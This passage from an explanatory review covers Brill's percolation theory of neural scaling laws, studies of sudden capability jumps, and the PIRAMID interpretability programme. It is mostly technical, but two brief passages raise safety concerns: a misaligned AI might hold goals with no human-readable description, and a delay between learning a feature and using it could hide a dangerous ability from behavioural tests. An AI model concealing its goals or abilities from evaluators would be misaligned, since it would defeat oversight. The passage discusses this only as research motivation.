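This predicts that the transition will take twice as much training when there are four times as many properties. Lubana and colleagues found this pattern when they checked whether the model gave entities suitable descriptions. In their main experiment, the model reached 30 to 35% accuracy on this check, while memorising the training pairs would have given at most 20%.

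The prediction did not hold for a task that depended on the same knowledge. When the model had to put scrambled descriptive sentences back in order, the transition time grew with the number of properties raised to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties meant eight times as much training. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. The researchers could not explain this, but suspected that the task also depended on other mechanisms the model was learning.

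Lubana and colleagues found a useful warning sign. The model learned grammar after about 100 training steps and learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together after about 1,000. Scores on the narrower tasks jumped shortly after this second change. They therefore suggest measuring the underlying structure directly. That requires knowing the structure, and they knew it because they had designed the language. They left open whether the method could predict skills in real language models.

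Their theory is compatible with Brill's because it covers a step he leaves out. He assumes a model needs almost no capacity to work out which cluster an input belongs to. In their experiments, working out which things belong together itself caused sudden improvement. A version of Brill's theory that included this step could predict jumps that his present formulas do not.

### Learning where to attend

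A transformer contains attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced several skills that appear suddenly to these heads. They studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random starting points for each size and copies saved throughout training. The tasks included copying a string of numbers, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence referred to.

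Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the starting point. In one 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between two copies saved 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause this jump.

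To test what caused the improvement, the researchers copied attention patterns from the first version of a model that could do a task into the version saved just before it. Copying the patterns from 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. They tested one prompt at a time because different prompts for the same task began to work at different training steps, so an average over many prompts would look smoother.

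This jump is much steeper than Brill's corner. Suppose the probability rose from 0.01 to 0.6 around step 50,000 (the starting probability and the step are invented). The loss on that token would fall about ninefold while the model saw only 2% more data. A power law would need an exponent of about 110 to fall that fast, compared with a c/D of about 1 for a ReLU network in Brill's theory. The comparison is loose because he describes fully trained models, not moments within a training run. Still, gradual approximation is very unlikely to explain a change this quick.

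Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to study what makes an attention pattern hard to find. In one task, each output bit depended on whether the number of ones among three of 16 input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly each time the network found the right inputs for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right inputs, the network learned the task almost immediately.

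The task was hardest when each output depended on about half the inputs, which is also when there are the most possible patterns. There are about 13,000 ways to choose 8 inputs from 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* suggests that the network is in effect searching through these patterns. This would explain why larger models, which have more heads to search with, succeed earlier. The evidence from real language models is limited to elementary skills and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

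Baherwani and colleagues say their findings support the quanta account. Brill's view can accommodate the findings that larger models acquire more skills and that many small jumps add up to a smooth total loss. It cannot explain why models of the same size, trained on the same data, learn a skill at different times or not at all. In his ideal case, such models would learn the same clusters equally well. The type of network also affects learning in ways the structure of data does not determine. MLP-Mixer, which combines tokens using fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the odd-or-even task about ten times faster than a transformer.

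Brill could reply that these tasks fall under his fourth complication. The odd-or-even task has its structure built into the input format, and copying a string depends on the form of the tokens rather than their meaning. But this reply would put the best-documented jumps in an area where the theory makes no predictions.

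## 2025 and 2026: tests, replies and the turn to interpretability

Brill's 2024 simulation used a nearest-neighbour learner that had access to each cluster's full graph, so it did not show whether a neural network working from raw inputs would follow the same curves. A researcher whom Brill mentored through SPAR, an AI safety research programme, tried to find out.

### A test with neural networks

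A neural network takes lists of numbers as input, so a cluster first had to become a set of points in space. The researcher started from one point, gave it a random number of neighbours (one on average), placed each neighbour a random step away, and repeated this from every new point. In a space with many dimensions, random steps are nearly always almost perpendicular to each other, so the branches rarely collide. The test used a single cluster at the critical threshold, so it could check only c/D, the rate at which the error on one cluster falls, and not the distribution of cluster sizes.

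The results for nearest-neighbour regression matched the theory. With c = 2 and D = 4, the error should fall with a slope of −0.5 on a logarithmic plot, and the fitted slope over ten runs was −0.49. Changing the dimension of the surrounding space made no difference, as predicted.

ReLU networks should improve faster, with a slope of −1. In two attempts, the slopes were about −0.7 and −0.5, even after extensive tuning of the training settings. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 times the resources at a slope of −1, about 27 times at −0.7 and 100 times at −0.5.

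The researcher first checked whether the cluster had four dimensions. Several standard estimators gave noisy and conflicting estimates, though some settled at 4. The method Sharma and Kaplan had used, which measures the dimension inside the trained network, did not settle at 4. It works only if the network has learned the function well and the function varies in every direction along the cluster, because a network can discard directions that don't affect its output.

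The researcher then suspected that the target functions were too simple. They came from small networks with random weights, and plots showed that many of them hardly varied. Deeper random networks produced more strongly curved functions, which gave the predicted slope, but only from about 100 to 200. Functions made by adding random waves gave the predicted slope from about 1,000 to 10,000 but not beyond. The wave functions were also harder for networks to learn, so imperfect training could explain why the agreement stopped.

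Simplicity does not easily explain the shortfall, because in Sharma and Kaplan's theory networks should learn unusually simple functions faster, which would make the slope steeper than −1. A simple function could still flatten the measured curve if the network soon reached a level of error set by imperfect training, but the project did not show that this happened. The researcher also had trouble reproducing scaling results on ordinary smooth surfaces, so the problem may not be specific to percolation clusters.

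Brill's theory describes an ideal learner, so networks that fall short of the ideal do not refute it, but they do make it harder to use for forecasting. If c/D is between 0.5 and 0.7 for networks as people train them, Brill's formulas would still give an exponent of about 0.5 for data, but the exponent for capacity would fall from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.7. Forecasts of single skills would change more, because a skill improves much more gradually after learning starts when c/D is 0.5 than when it is 1. A forecaster would have to measure c/D for the training method in use instead of taking it from the theory.

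### Loss without capabilities

Others also trace scaling laws to the data, but without percolation. One argument, posted on LessWrong in 2026, is that scaling laws come from the data and therefore explain very little about capabilities.

The argument starts from covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of quantities in the data varies together. A dataset's covariance can be broken down into separate patterns of variation, ranked by how much of the total variation each accounts for. If these amounts fall as a power law, so does the loss. Maloney and colleagues, whom Brill cites, derived scaling laws for a "random feature" model trained on such data. The model's error follows a power law even though it never learns a new feature. Its internal features keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only how the model combines them.

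Someone could therefore build an artificial dataset with the same covariance as human language but no grammar, facts or reasoning. A large model trained on it would improve at the predicted rate but gain no useful skills. On this argument, capabilities must come from structure that covariance does not capture, such as the way concepts combine.

Brill had already written that the link between loss and capabilities can be complex, and the argument was not a reply to him. His theory also contains more than covariance, since the clusters specify which inputs call for the same behaviour. But the clusters are independent, so the theory doesn't explain how one skill could help with another or how simpler skills could combine into a complex one. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson list the lack of such compositional relationships as a limitation of their 2026 model. This is a serious limitation for forecasting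 abilities such as programming, which combine many skills.

Another data-based account, from 2025, held that scaling laws arise because networks learn the patterns in the data's covariance in order of size. Its author revised it in August 2026 because a power law in the covariance was necessary but not sufficient. Records of flips from many differently biased coins could show such a power law, but a model would learn everything useful by estimating each coin's bias. For scaling to continue, the data must offer something new to learn at every level of detail.

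In the revised account, this happens when the data form a hierarchy of categories and each finer level adds, in total, about as much useful information as the level above. If the finer levels add much less, a few coarse facts cover nearly everything there is to learn, and if they add much more, the details look like noise to any learner of realistic size. The account resembles Brill's argument that learning is both useful and efficient only near the critical threshold, though it does not mention him. Neither argument is backed by measurements showing that language is near the critical point.

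### When developers change the data

Forecasts also depend on which data developers choose. To use invented ranks, suppose advanced mathematics is about millionth among the things a model could learn from ordinary web text, and developers filter and generate text until it is about ten-thousandth. With alpha and c/D both at 1, Brill's formulas imply that an ideal model would start learning it at about 92,000 units of capacity instead of 13.8 million, a 150-fold reduction. A random sample would reach it after about 100 million examples instead of a trillion. A skill could therefore appear in a new family of models that is no larger than the last one, and a forecaster relying on the old ranks would miss it.

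Brill's formulas don't cover reinforcement learning, which departs further from their assumptions of a fixed body of data and random sampling. A model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, so the examples it learns from depend on what it can already do. Developers have not publicly agreed on scaling laws for this stage comparable to the Chinchilla results for pre-training. In the discussion of *Dmitry's Koan*, Brill suggested considering another scaling variable, the computation a system uses while solving a problem, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero, but he did not work out what law it would follow.

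### Brill's reasons for studying safety

In the impact statement of the 2024 paper, Brill wrote that a better theory of scaling laws may help in crafting policies that keep advanced systems beneficial and safe. He also cited a 2024 review of the obstacles to making language models safe. In it, Anwar and colleagues asked how to unify the theories of scaling and how the data limit the scaling exponents, two of the questions Brill's paper addresses.

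When Brill announced the paper on LessWrong, he said he next wanted to test its predictions on more realistic toy models, extend the theory to allow for in-context learning, and explore its implications for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining its internal parts. Interpretability has since become his main subject.

Brill gave a talk in June 2026, which the German AI safety organisation SAIGE announced in *Physics-Informed Research for Ambitious AI Safety*. The notice presents the motive as avoiding existential risks from superintelligent, misaligned systems. It describes physics as a source of methods for modelling learning tasks and thereby interpreting what AI systems learn.

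In a forum comment, Brill gave a more specific reason to expect interpretation to be difficult. Brill argued that a misaligned system could have a goal with no compact description in human concepts, contrary to some researchers' hope that intelligent systems will converge on concepts people can also grasp. To understand one unfamiliar concept, a person might first have to learn all the simpler concepts it is built on. This matters for proposals to make an AI safe by replacing its goal, which probably require identifying the original goal first.

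### Three kinds of feature

In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2024) used the percolation model to predict what features researchers should find inside a network. He completed the first version in October 2024 and revised it in March 2025. Features are the properties of an input that a network represents internally, and Brill argued that identifying and auditing them would be a crucial step towards making networks safe.

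Brill divided features into three kinds. Context features identify the cluster an input belongs to, and the smaller groups within that cluster. He cited as likely examples neurons in Pythia models that respond to French text, Go programming code or US patent documents. Component features locate an input within its cluster, so that the network can compute the right answer there. Surface features capture patterns in the format of the data, such as the superficial image patterns that let tiny changes fool a classifier. He also included in this group features for modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces), because they reflect logical necessity rather than facts about the world.

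According to Brill, a larger model gains context features as it discovers more clusters, and adds or adjusts component features as it models known clusters better. This suggests a way to predict some jumps in skill, though he does not propose it. If a test gives no credit until the error is low, a model may begin learning the relevant cluster at a fifteenth of the capacity at which its score jumps. A new context feature appearing between those two capacities would be an early sign of the jump. Researchers would still have to find the feature and recognise which task it served.

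The paper's predictions mainly concern sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The method assumes that only a few features are active at once, which Brill expects to be true mainly for data near or below the critical threshold, where each input belongs to one cluster among many. Far above the threshold, a single cluster dominates and many component features are active together, so the method should work poorly.

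His model also offers an explanation for feature splitting, a known problem with these autoencoders. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, one broad feature often breaks up into several narrow ones. A feature for sport might become separate features for football and tennis. In a percolation cluster, groups contain smaller groups at every scale, so one would expect splitting, whereas if the true features were a simple list, a larger dictionary should just find more of them. Brill therefore favours tools that look for a hierarchy.

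Researchers had already observed feature splitting, so it is weak evidence for the model. Brill's more distinctive prediction is that component features should generally need four dimensions, because the clusters have an intrinsic dimension of four. Engels and colleagues had found multidimensional features for days of the week and months of the year, but these formed circles, and Brill acknowledged that this contrasted with his prediction.

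Brill's view of data also affects what counts as memorisation. In his comments on *Dmitry's Koan*, Brill pointed out that a small model with unlimited data learns the most important clusters and omits the rare ones, so knowledge of rare clusters looks like memorisation. A large model with little data learns a rough version of everything, so fine details and exceptions look like memorisation. An interpretability method that removes "memorised" details could therefore remove different things depending on whether researchers vary the model's size or the amount of data.

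### Datasets with known answers

Nobody has a list of the true features of natural language, so researchers can't easily check whether an interpretability tool has found them. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson address this with artificial datasets whose features they know because they built them in.

They start with each point in a cluster as its own group, then add the links between points one at a time, in random order. Each link merges two groups into one, which gets a hidden variable with a random value. This produces a tree in which the top variable applies to the whole cluster and lower ones apply to progressively smaller groups. The target value for a point is the sum of all the hidden variables that apply to it, scaled so that deep branches do not produce larger values.

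Simulating percolation directly in 100 dimensions would be impossible, so the researchers devised a shortcut. They arrange the points in a circle in random order, pick a point at random and link it to a random point in the next group round the circle, which merges the two groups. They repeat this until one group remains. The resulting clusters have the right statistics, and the running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points.

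They trained a feed-forward network (one without attention) on a single cluster of 200,000 points, and a wider one on a dataset with many clusters. The networks explained 94% and 88% of the variation in the target values, about the same as nearest-neighbour regression, while a linear model explained 51% and 39%. The networks learned from raw coordinates, without the graphs and cluster labels that Brill had supplied in 2024. But they trained only one size of network on each dataset, so the experiment does not provide a scaling exponent.

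They then used linear probes, which predict a hidden variable from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. The probes recovered the hidden variables more accurately from the activations than from the raw inputs. The advantage was smaller for variables that mattered more to the total error, perhaps because large groups are already visible in the layout of the inputs. The probes did about equally well at every layer, which suggests that the network may not build the hierarchy step by step.

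The probes show that information about the hidden variables is present, but not that the network uses it. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson say that researchers would need to intervene on the activations to determine whether it does. The datasets consist of vectors with numerical targets, so the method does not yet apply to tokens or classification.

Brill's value of alpha = 1 depends on cluster sizes falling with rank as k^(−2), but in the paper's multi-cluster data they fall as k^(−2/3). Most points lie in small clusters, and the researchers removed every cluster with fewer than 500 points before training. By the paper's formulas, that leaves only about 6% of the points. Scaling measurements on these datasets are therefore unlikely to show the 2024 exponents unless the clusters are sampled differently.

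### PIRAMID

In 2026 Principles of Intelligence set up a research division called PIRAMID, short for Physics-Informed Research for Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability Development. It has three teams. As SAIGE notes, Brill leads the team on data models and validation. Dmitry Vaintrob leads the team on learning theory, and Andrew Mack leads the team on interpretability tools.

Brill's team plans to turn the percolation datasets into a public benchmark for interpretability tools. The team wants to test whether sparse autoencoders show feature splitting on this data as they do on language, and to intervene on networks' activations to see which hidden variables the networks use. It also wants to find out whether natural datasets have a hierarchical structure, and how to measure it. The forecasting theory needs that evidence too, because it assumes clusters that nobody has yet found in natural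 data.

The work closest to predicting sudden skills is by Vaintrob's team, which plans to classify the kinds of sudden change that occur during training and develop measures to detect them early. The team is interested in the delay between a network acquiring a feature and that feature affecting its behaviour, because a long delay could hide a dangerous ability from behavioural tests.

Mack's team has a preliminary result on small networks learning modular addition. These networks can go through grokking, in which they first memorise the training examples and much later learn the general rule. The team tracked how closely certain directions in the training dynamics matched the features the networks eventually used. The match improved fastest near the onset of grokking. The team is considering whether such a measure could give early warning, but here researchers already knew which features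 to look for.

Brill has also continued to work on scaling. His 2025 paper *A model for scaling laws of general intelligence*, which he and Ingebretsen Carlson cite, uses data compatible with the percolation model. In its plans for PIRAMID, his team still lists the scaling laws of fractal clusters and of collections of surfaces with power-law sizes as questions for future work.
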